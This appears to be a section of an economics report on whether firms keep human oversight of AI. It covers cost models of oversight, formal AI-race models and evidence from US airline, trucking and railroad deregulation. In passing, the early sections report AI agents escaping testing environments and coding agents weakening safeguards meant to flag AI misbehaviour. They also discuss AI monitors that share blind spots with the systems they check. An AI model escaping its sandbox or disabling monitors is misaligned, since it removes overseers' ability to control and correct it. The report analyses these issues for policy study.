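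One reason for a firm to keep oversight is that it prevents accidents. If an accident would cost the firm 5,500 and oversight reduces its profit by 275 a year, oversight is worth its cost when it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by at least five percentage points. But owners count only the harm they have to pay for. If courts made the firm pay only a fifth of the 5,500, oversight would have to lower the chance by at least 25 points. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the central market failure and want stricter liability to correct it. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

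Reputation gives a protected firm less reason to keep oversight than it gives a firm with competitors, because a protected firm's disappointed customers have nowhere else to go. Reputation matters more if the protection depends on a regulator or on public goodwill. The owners' belief that people should control AI can also be enough to keep oversight in place. They could give up 12% of their profit and still be rich, but they would have to keep turning down higher bids for the company.

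Owners also need to see that oversight works. After human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo completed changes more often, and the number of later fixes stayed flat. A manager would see little reason in those figures to hire more reviewers. However, the measures are crude and would miss a rare but serious fault that had not yet caused trouble.

### If AI makes oversight cheaper too

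The formula's weakest point is its assumption that AI doesn't change the cost of oversight. If AI divides that cost by m, the ratio becomes 1 + hk/(m(1 − h)), so the result depends on how fast oversight gets cheaper compared with everything else. With h at 10%, a firm that can survive a ratio of 1.5 can keep oversight as long as k is no more than 4.5 times m. If k reaches 100, m has to be at least about 22. If k and m rise together, the ratio stays at about 1.1, and no value of k would push the firm past its limit.

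Some evidence suggests that AI can do much of the checking. Agents at OpenAI had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Catalini and colleagues still expect verification to fall behind, because it depends on human time and on experience that people gain by doing routine work. If AI does the routine work, fewer juniors will become experts who can check its work. Their model is theoretical and has no measured value for m. They think better tools for observing AI and better training for people could narrow the gap.

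The cheapest option is to have AI check AI. *FinancialAuditBench* includes 45 tasks in which ten models reviewed completed working papers. Every model improved the average score, but errors remained and some papers got worse. Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence, because a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the same mistakes. The checking system also needs protection. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

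Such checks may be useful, but on their own they are not human oversight, and neither is a nominal sign-off. By that standard, the software company's figure of 68% is too high. A person approved about half of all changes without comment and left a written remark on only 21%, down from 39%. Reviewers who left no comment may still have read the code, so the true share lies between 21% and 68%.

Random sampling would cut costs and leave people in control of the check. Suppose an insurer's reviewers read 1,000 of its million decisions, chosen at random, and can halt the system if they find a fault. A fault that affects 1% of decisions would appear about ten times in the sample, so they would almost certainly find it. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would wrong 100 policyholders, and the sample would have a 90% chance of missing them all. Those policyholders could still appeal to have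 a person look at their cases, but the insurer would have to pay for each appeal. Reviewing the sample costs about the same whether the insurer makes a million decisions or ten million, so this kind of oversight is cheapest per customer for the largest firms, whether or not they are protected from competition.

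## Does having fewer AI developers make them more careful?

For a frontier developer, much of the drawback of being careful is that a rival might get ahead. If this is why developers cut corners, having fewer of them should make each one more careful. Researchers have tested this reasoning with formal models, in which they assume what developers want and work out what each would do. The results depend on these assumptions and are not measurements of real companies. In most of the models, having fewer developers reduces the danger. But two can be enough for a dangerous race, and a developer with no rivals is careful only if an accident would harm it enough.

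### The first model of an AI race

This research goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

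In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team lowers it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival winning, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

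Extra teams add to the danger here because a team that will probably lose anyway has little reason to protect its own success. They also add to the danger if every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams.

Having fewer teams can increase the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (μ) at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations. Reducing enmity lowers the risk whether teams know nobody's capability, only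 their own, or everyone's.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety in this model, because the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. That is a strong assumption, since the reviewing insurer could save $15 million a year by dismissing its reviewers even if it had no competitors.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

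There is also a critical market size, above which firms race to build AGI even though they expect to lose from it. Below that size, they expect to benefit. In an invented example, five firms have equal chances of winning the race, and there is a 50% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Safe AGI is worth 200 to the winner, and every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe. Each firm's expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is 25, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if it alone withdraws and the risk stays the same, it gives up the expected gain and still expects to lose 25. With four firms, the expected gain and loss are both 25, so four is the critical size. In the full model, the risk also rises with the number of firms.

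Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI on average. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. When the market is above the critical size, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

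Two of the remedies do not require fewer firms. If one firm convincingly commits to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious. This would add a competitor but could still lower the risk, so risk depends on more than the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these policies improve welfare only in some conditions.

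### Gan's race between three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between AI developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slowly usually reduces the danger because safety research has more time to make each new level of capability less risky.

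A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. A developer that arrives one year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

The result depends on how much safer a month's delay must make the race before a developer accepts it. Gan measures this as a reduction in the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race. For a racing developer, the threshold is

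Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less the same money is worth if it arrives a month later), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, the threshold falls to 0.25%, because no developer gains a lead and together they bear the whole risk.

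| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three developers, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
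| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this scenario, a merger that reduced three developers to two would lower the risk substantially, but the two remaining developers would still race far faster than the common rule allows. With a single developer, the formula again gives a threshold of 0.25%, so a monopolist would go as slowly as an industry under the common rule.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that three racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model calculates how much a common rule or a different number of developers would change the outcome.

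Gan also considers a case that starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe. The common rule lowers it to 3.8%, with a research share of 0.72%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the race would take about 48 months. The gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% case. In the 75% case, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. In the 25% case, it accounts for 44%, and the larger part comes from each developer bearing only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

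If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a fast race. The common rule also maximises only the developers' expected value. It leaves out customers' losses from waiting and outsiders' losses in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best delay for society.

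One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule for all three. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Rivals may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more encouraging result, in which one firm's commitment slows the others.

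Devoting more computing power to safety without capping speed also has a limited effect. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing developers would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow this race.

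Sharing every finding would slow the race as much as the common rule does. If developers published all their capability research immediately, they would all start from the same position and none could get ahead. Each developer would also face the same trade-off between speed and danger as the whole industry. With three developers, one that keeps its work private brings its own arrival forward by the full amount when it does extra research, but bears only a third of the added danger. If all three share everything, the same research brings arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third of the danger.

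In practice, developers release findings after a delay and keep some private, which restores part of the advantage of being ahead. Published research would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### Can two rivals slow down by themselves?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its research share once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, which is below the developers' top speed and which neither can change. AI poses no danger while it stays within what this knowledge can handle. Once the more advanced developer goes beyond that limit, a disaster could end both developers' profits at any moment.

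A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge grows at a rate g = 0.5. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both developers race, and at 0.5 if both keep pace with safety knowledge. If the rate of disaster is lower than the difference, 0.5, the two cannot sustain the slower pace, because either would gain by racing ahead.

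When the rate of disaster is above 1, constant racing is no longer stable. A leader that slows to the pace of safety knowledge gives up growth of α(1 − g), which is 1, but it gains more by avoiding danger, even if its rival races until it catches up. When the rate is between 0.5 and 1, the developers may both race or both go slowly. Each would prefer that both go slowly, but if it expects the other to race whatever happens, it does better to race too.

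Two self-interested developers may slow down without a merger or government help if the shared danger is high enough. Faster progress in safety and more patient owners also make this easier. But if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. Suppose a developer's new models stay secret for six months before release. If g is 0.5, racing during that time while its rival kept to the slower pace would give it a lead worth three months of work at full speed. When the danger is in the middle range, a slow pace can last only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten this period by tracking a company's internal models. Their model always has two developers, so we can't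 use it to determine whether restraint would last with a third.

### When competition makes firms more careful

Competition can also make firms slower to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release wins a larger market share, and everyone learns whether its system is safe. If being first is valuable enough, both firms may release too soon. But if their systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to risk releasing first. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit.

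Competition can increase safety spending by firms that deploy AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes several firms that use a model from one provider. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, and the agency can reduce them by paying for extra safety training.

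An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because other agencies have lost them. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's equations, a small cost cut by one firm is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. If γ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 with two firms and 2.33 with five.

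At the same γ, however, adding firms weakens each one's incentive to pay for safety, because each firm sells less and so gains less from avoiding mistakes. A cost cut is worth about a third less to each firm when there are five firms than when there are two. Tsoy compares competing firms with the same number of firms acting together, not with fewer competitors, so the result is a warning about allowing firms to coordinate. If the agencies agreed on safety spending to maximise their joint profit, they would spend less.

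The provider's safety work helps all of its customers, but it may spend too little on it because the fees it negotiates cover only part of the benefit. The more firms it serves, the more it gains from this work, so total investment in safety can fall at first as firms enter the market and then rise.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive out the others. The second assumption excludes the case that most concerns an incumbent with human reviewers, in which a cheaper rival takes its market.

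### What the results depend on

In these models, firms pursue their own gain, so the care they take separately can differ from what they would choose together. Whether they take too little or too much depends largely on who is hurt by an accident. In the race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe hurts every developer, but each counts only its own loss and so has too little reason to prevent it. In Tsoy's model, a mistake hurts the firm that makes it and helps its rivals, which gives each firm an extra reason to be careful. Less competition could therefore reduce the danger of a shared catastrophe, while an agreement between rivals could weaken their incentive to avoid everyday mistakes.

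The models also differ on whether it is safer for developers to know about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that knows a rival is close may take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visible progress helps because each developer can respond if the other speeds up. The main difference is that teams in the older Armstrong model choose only once, so they cannot respond to what others do. In Gan's model, publishing research removes the lead rather than only revealing who has it. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, which favours the more recent results, but news that a rival is close could still set off a race.

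In the race models, a single developer is careful mainly because a catastrophe would destroy its own business. Choi and colleagues show that this may not be enough. In their model, a monopolist releases an AI system at the right time only if the harm to others divided by the firm's own liability equals the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit. Suppose an accident would cause 750 in harm to others and 250 in liability for the firm, while a safe product would bring 100 in benefit to customers and 100 in profit to the firm. The first ratio is 3 and the second is 1, so the monopolist has too much reason to release early. Making the firm pay for more of the harm could correct this, but removing its rivals would not.

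None of these models measures human oversight directly. Slower development gives people more time to examine AI systems and build ways to stop them, but a developer might use the time to automate its safety research. A firm in Tsoy's model could replace its reviewers with a better-trained chatbot and count as safer. Most of the models also leave out the political downsides of consolidation. In those models, a merger counts as an improvement if it makes a catastrophe less likely, regardless of who then controls the technology.

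## What happened to safety when airlines, trucking and railroads were deregulated?

Between 1978 and 1980, the US Congress ended much of the economic regulation of airlines, trucking companies and railroads. The laws changed who could enter these markets and what firms could charge, but left the safety rules in place. Accidents then became rarer in all three industries. This is not what one would expect if profits from protected markets had been paying for costly precautions, because firms should then have cut those precautions once competition reduced the profits. The evidence of harm is stronger for small airlines and badly paid truck drivers than for either industry as a whole. Railroads differ because deregulation made them richer, and they still cut their crews.

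### What did the three laws remove?

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. For four decades, it let no new company join the large "trunk" airlines on the main routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a survey of research on airline safety, repeats economists' argument that airlines unable to compete on price competed on service instead. Some of the rent from high fares therefore went into extra costs, not profit. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls over about five years. The number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 (Moses and Savage, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, 1990).

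The Interstate Commerce Commission controlled entry to trucking. Its licences often specified which goods a company could carry and which roads it could use. Trucking companies also set rates together under an exemption from antitrust law. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made licences much easier to get and restricted joint rate-setting.

The same commission regulated railroads, but restrained them at least as much as it protected them. A railroad needed permission to change its rates or close a line that lost money, while trucks took away its most profitable freight. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with customers and give up unprofitable lines more easily. Few new railroads could afford to build competing track, so the act gave existing ones more freedom to use their market power. Unlike the airline and trucking laws, which reduced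 firms' protection, the act is therefore a test of what firms do with better finances.

McKenzie (1991), a supporter of airline deregulation, wrote in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that "safety was never deregulated". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified airlines, pilots and aircraft, and other federal agencies kept their safety powers over trucks and trains. Competition could therefore lead companies to drop only precautions that went beyond the rules or that inspectors failed to enforce.

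### Airline accidents before and after 1978

By McKenzie's count, the large airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, even though they carried far more passengers in the later period. But jets and better air traffic control had been making flying safer for decades. To judge deregulation's effect, we need to know whether accidents fell as fast after it as before.

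Rose fitted a trend to accidents per departure from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990. The actual rates stayed close to the trend but were slightly above it in the last four years. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, had data up to 1996. When he fitted a trend to the whole period and allowed for a change after 1978, he found no significant change. But when he extended the 1960–78 trend, accidents per departure ended up well above it, because the rate had hardly fallen since about 1980.

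Airline deaths per passenger mile kept falling in line with the earlier trend until several very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. The rate fell partly because the average journey had become 20% longer, and most of the danger is in take-off and landing. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, are more pessimistic than Savage and report that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978.

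Savage's explanation is that technology stopped advancing. Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the core of the domestic fleet in 1996. He thought it "a stretch" to blame deregulation for that, but we can't rule it out because no comparable American airline industry stayed regulated.

The causes of accidents give some reassurance that airlines did not cut essential maintenance. Rose describes research by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, who compared 1970–78 with 1979–85. At the established airlines, accidents per departure fell by 54%, and those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had cut essential maintenance, equipment-failure accidents should have fallen by less than the others.

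### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year. She followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's accidents with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking losses caused by an accident for a cause of it. She also allowed for the length of flights, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

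A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management simply explains both high profits and few accidents.

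The effect was clearest at the smallest airlines in the sample, where a margin five percentage points lower was associated with roughly 11% to 15% more accidents. Margins had no clear effect at the largest airlines. Rose found a similar pattern in 1981–86 for reported incidents, which are hazards that don't result in an accident. A margin five points higher was associated with about 20% fewer incidents at the smallest airlines and 10% to 12% fewer at medium-sized ones, but more incidents at the largest.

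Rose suggests that inspectors may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can more easily borrow or use their reserves in a bad year. Her data can't show which explains the difference. If reserves do, financial strength protects spending on safety, which is a premise of the argument for market power. If inspection does, the regulator protects it.

Savage points out that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have been quicker to buy safer jets. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, he describes a study of 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 by Georges Dionne and colleagues. Among the small airlines, those with higher margins had more accidents, the opposite of Rose's result, but those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. One possible reason is that an airline can raise its margin by spending less on maintenance,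 in which case profit is a poor guide to how much a firm spends on safety.

Peter Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU, the university where he worked. Each 10% above or below the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen thinks people take risks, perhaps without realising it, to reach a goal they have almost met. If so, large rents would make a firm more careful only if its owners didn't raise their targets to match. But airlines close to their targets may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

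Secure profits may also make firms slower to respond to a warning. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that after an accident that destroyed an aircraft, airlines sold more of their aircraft to replace models they thought less reliable. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased these sales by 55% and the more profitable ones by 29%. The researchers explain that a struggling airline is less able to survive a scandal. They add that more profitable airlines are generally ahead on safety, so they may have had less to fix.

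Market concentration has only a weak connection with accidents. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, counted accidents and serious incidents at US airlines in each month from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was followed by 8% to 9% more of them three months later, though this result depended on the three-month delay. Increases in market concentration were associated with fewer accidents and serious incidents, but this result was not significant at the 5% level and may be due to chance. Industry-wide figures also can't show which airlines cut back, or whether the airlines that gained market share were the ones that became safer.

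### How can weak airlines cut corners without raising the accident rate?

A few careless firms hardly change the accident rate of a whole industry. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 12% of departures by large carriers. Savage assumed, based on Rose's results, that their accident rate was 14.8% above normal. That would raise the industry's rate by only 1.8%, much less than it varies from year to year. The table gives his estimates of the deaths that deregulation added in this and two other ways.

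| Source of extra risk | Flights or passengers affected each year | Assumed risk compared with established airlines | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines in financial trouble | 960,000 departures | 15% higher | 2.5 |
| New airlines | 145,000 departures | 50% higher | 1.3 |
| Small commuter aircraft replacing jets | 8.5 million passengers or more | About seven times as high in the early 1980s, falling to about twice | 5.2 to 8 |

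The total is 9 to 12 deaths a year. Savage estimates that deregulation also saved 200 to 300 lives a year, because people who would have driven took cheaper flights instead. He calls some of these estimates crude.

An airline in financial trouble has an incentive to take risks. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage explains that passengers cannot see how well an airline trains its pilots or maintains its aircraft, so one that does less can still charge the usual fare. It saves money immediately, while a crash may be years away. If it expects to be bankrupt by then, it can expect other people to bear much of the cost. Its earlier spending also protects it for a while, because pilots keep the skills they learned and aircraft take time to wear out, so it may close before its accident rate rises.

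Pilots reported some of this pressure in a 1986 survey by their union. Ten percent said their airline frequently pressed them to break the rules by flying with equipment out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. About half thought their aircraft had too many overdue repairs. Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say maintenance had declined. The union had an interest in criticising deregulation, but that doesn't explain why answers varied with an airline's finances.

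New airlines had a mixed safety record after deregulation. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85. They found no evidence that the new airlines were less safe, and weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance. Airlines that entered later did worse. Savage calculated that in 1991–95, new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 for established ones. Every entrant needed FAA approval before it could fly, so these figures are for newcomers that had to meet the same rules as incumbents.

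### Did airlines keep paying for maintenance and inspection?

Accident rates are only indirect evidence of whether firms kept paying people to do safety checks. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied maintenance more directly, using the histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney engines. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls, even after he controlled for other influences. Engines did not shut down in flight more often, but with so few engines, Kennet could have missed a small increase in such a rare event.

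Kennet's *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994) compares the same histories with a model in which an airline weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of an engine failure. It reports that the model fits what airlines did after deregulation but not what they did before. Together with the longer gaps between overhauls, this suggests that protected airlines overhauled engines more often than their own costs justified.

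Of the airline evidence, Kennet's results best match the argument that market power protects oversight. Firms with slack paid for skilled checking, and competition led them to do less of it. But the extra overhauls don't seem to have prevented many failures. Kennet thinks airlines may have improved the quality of each overhaul by focusing less on minor problems between overhauls. A regulator would have had to count both overhauls and shutdowns to see that overhauls fell while shutdowns did not change.

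*The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs shifted from the trunk airlines, the old protected firms, to smaller ones. Looking only at the trunk airlines would therefore exaggerate how much of this work disappeared. Real wages at the trunk airlines changed little.

Government inspection declined more clearly. FAA staff numbers had been falling since the early 1970s and kept falling until 1984, although the agency had many new airlines to certify. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. Moses and Savage quote an FAA official who said that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". They blame the government's wish to restrain public spending, not competition between airlines. Airlines still had a legal duty to operate safely, but fewer people checked whether they met it. The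 decline in inspection did not show up in accident rates at the time.

### Truck drivers' pay and hours

In federal statistics, deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from about 6,000 in 1980 to about 5,300 in 1990, while trucks drove about a third more miles, so the death rate per mile fell by about a third. But the rate for all road traffic fell by slightly more, as more people wore seat belts and cars became safer. Also in the 1980s, Congress paid states to inspect more trucks and set national standards for truck drivers' licences. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1980 can't separate the effects of deregulation from those of these other changes.

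Competition can affect safety more directly through drivers' pay. New companies, many of them non-union, undercut the established ones, and wages fell. The decline was 50% over 40 years, according to slides from UGPTI (2018), a transportation research institute in North Dakota. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, so at a lower rate they have to drive farther to earn the same income and may drive while tired. Federal limits on working hours stayed in force, but for decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify.

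The best-known evidence on pay comes from J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company that raised its drivers' wages by an average of 39.1% in February 1997. The economist Michael Belzer and his colleagues studied 11,540 drivers over 26 months, half before the raise and half after. At the average rate of about 30 cents a mile, each extra cent reduced a driver's probability of crashing by 11%, according to Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety*. The effect was smaller at higher pay rates.

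The reason crashes fell is less clear. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, found that drivers hired before the raise who stayed afterwards had fewer crashes, even after allowing for their experience. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced drivers. The company also introduced a safety bonus after the raise, which may account for part of the improvement.

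Later work by Belzer also found that better pay helped a large trucking company keep experienced drivers, whose crashes cost less. Whether higher pay improves drivers or attracts better ones matters little for a single company but a great deal for the whole industry, because companies can't all hire the most experienced drivers at once.

Owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, may feel the pressure more strongly than employees because they decide whether to replace worn brakes and pay for new ones out of that month's income. The J.B. Hunt results come from employed drivers, so they may not apply to owner-operators.

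Studies that compare many companies are less consistent. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* finds fewer crashes at companies that operate within one state and whose drivers earn more relative to local household incomes. Another study by Belzer, of companies that cross state lines, links better benefits to fewer crashes. But higher pay per mile was associated with either more or fewer crashes, depending on what a company already paid new drivers.

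BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes research on more than 40,000 companies, which found that the link between pay and safety weakens when jobs are scarce or companies' costs rise. Competitive pressure may therefore reduce what a company gains from paying more, as well as how much it can afford to pay.

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review this evidence. Their report, *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), lists training, safety culture, equipment and road conditions among the many other influences on crashes. The effect of any one factor is therefore hard to isolate, and companies keep much of the relevant data private, as Safety+Health reported. The National Academies recommended that the Department of Transportation use its data collection to learn more. Pay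 plausibly affects crashes, and the effect may be large, but its size is uncertain outside a few companies.

### Did richer railroads become safer?

By the 1970s, several American railroads had gone bankrupt, including Penn Central in 1970, and others had postponed repairs for so long that trains had to run slowly over thousands of miles of worn track. After the Staggers Act, railroads closed or sold many weak lines, earned better returns and spent heavily on the track they kept. Train accidents fell from about 8,200 in 1980 to 2,900 in 1990, according to federal statistics. The number of accidents per million train miles fell by nearly 60%, from about 11.4 to 4.7.

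We can't say how much of the improvement in railroad safety came from the act, because these figures compare the industry with its own past and not with similar railroads that stayed regulated. Better finances plausibly made railroads safer, since worn track causes derailments. But accidents had already peaked in 1978, two years before the act, and the federal government had also been paying to rebuild the track of Conrail, the company it created from Penn Central and other bankrupt lines. Closing the worst lines would have reduced accidents even if railroads had repaired nothing. The statistics also leave out accidents that cause little damage, and the government raised the threshold for reporting as prices rose.

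Railroads cut jobs even as their finances improved. The largest railroads employed about 458,000 people in 1980 and 216,000 in 1990, although they carried about an eighth more freight in 1990. Freight crews shrank from four or more people to two or three. Crew members used to ride in a caboose at the back of the train and watch for overheated wheels and loose equipment, but detectors beside the track and an electronic device on the last car took over much of this work.

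Union agreements, and in some states minimum-crew laws, had kept larger crews on trains when railroads could hardly afford them. Once the railroads had more money, they negotiated smaller crews. Good track recovers at least part of its cost by reducing delays and damage, but the railroads saw little return from larger crews. The owners of an AI firm protected from competition could likewise spend their rents on more reliable systems and dismiss the human reviewers.

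### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

A plane crash is hard to hide, and federal investigators publish their findings about its cause. Even so, investors and customers punish the airline only modestly. Rose cites a study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman in which an airline's shares fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident. After deregulation, such an airline lost 10% to 15% of one month's passengers, though that estimate is imprecise. Customers would have more trouble punishing an insurer for weak oversight of its AI, because someone whose claim the system wrongly rejected may never learn that no person read it.

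People's willingness to report less serious lapses depends heavily on what happens to them when they do. Between 1968 and 1971, the FAA did not penalise people involved in near collisions. When it ended this immunity, reports fell by 83% in a year, from 1,350 to 231, according to McKenzie. There is no reason to think flying became that much safer. Companies have a similar reason not to report failures of AI oversight when reporting is voluntary, so few reports could mean either good oversight or fear of the consequences.

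Competition may also put more pressure on human oversight of AI than deregulation put on airline safety. Savage cites an estimate that deregulation reduced real air fares by 8.6%. New airlines still needed pilots and mechanics because the technology and the law required them, so their cost advantage came mostly from lower wages and better use of aircraft. A firm that lets AI make its decisions without review may save a much larger share of its costs. The survival of most airline precautions after 1978 is therefore weak evidence that human oversight of AI would survive competition where no law requires it.

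Human review of AI also has a different purpose from aircraft maintenance. Engine overhauls are useful because they prevent failures, so passengers lose nothing if fewer overhauls prevent just as many. But a firm that dismissed the people who review its AI would give up human control even if it made no more mistakes than before.

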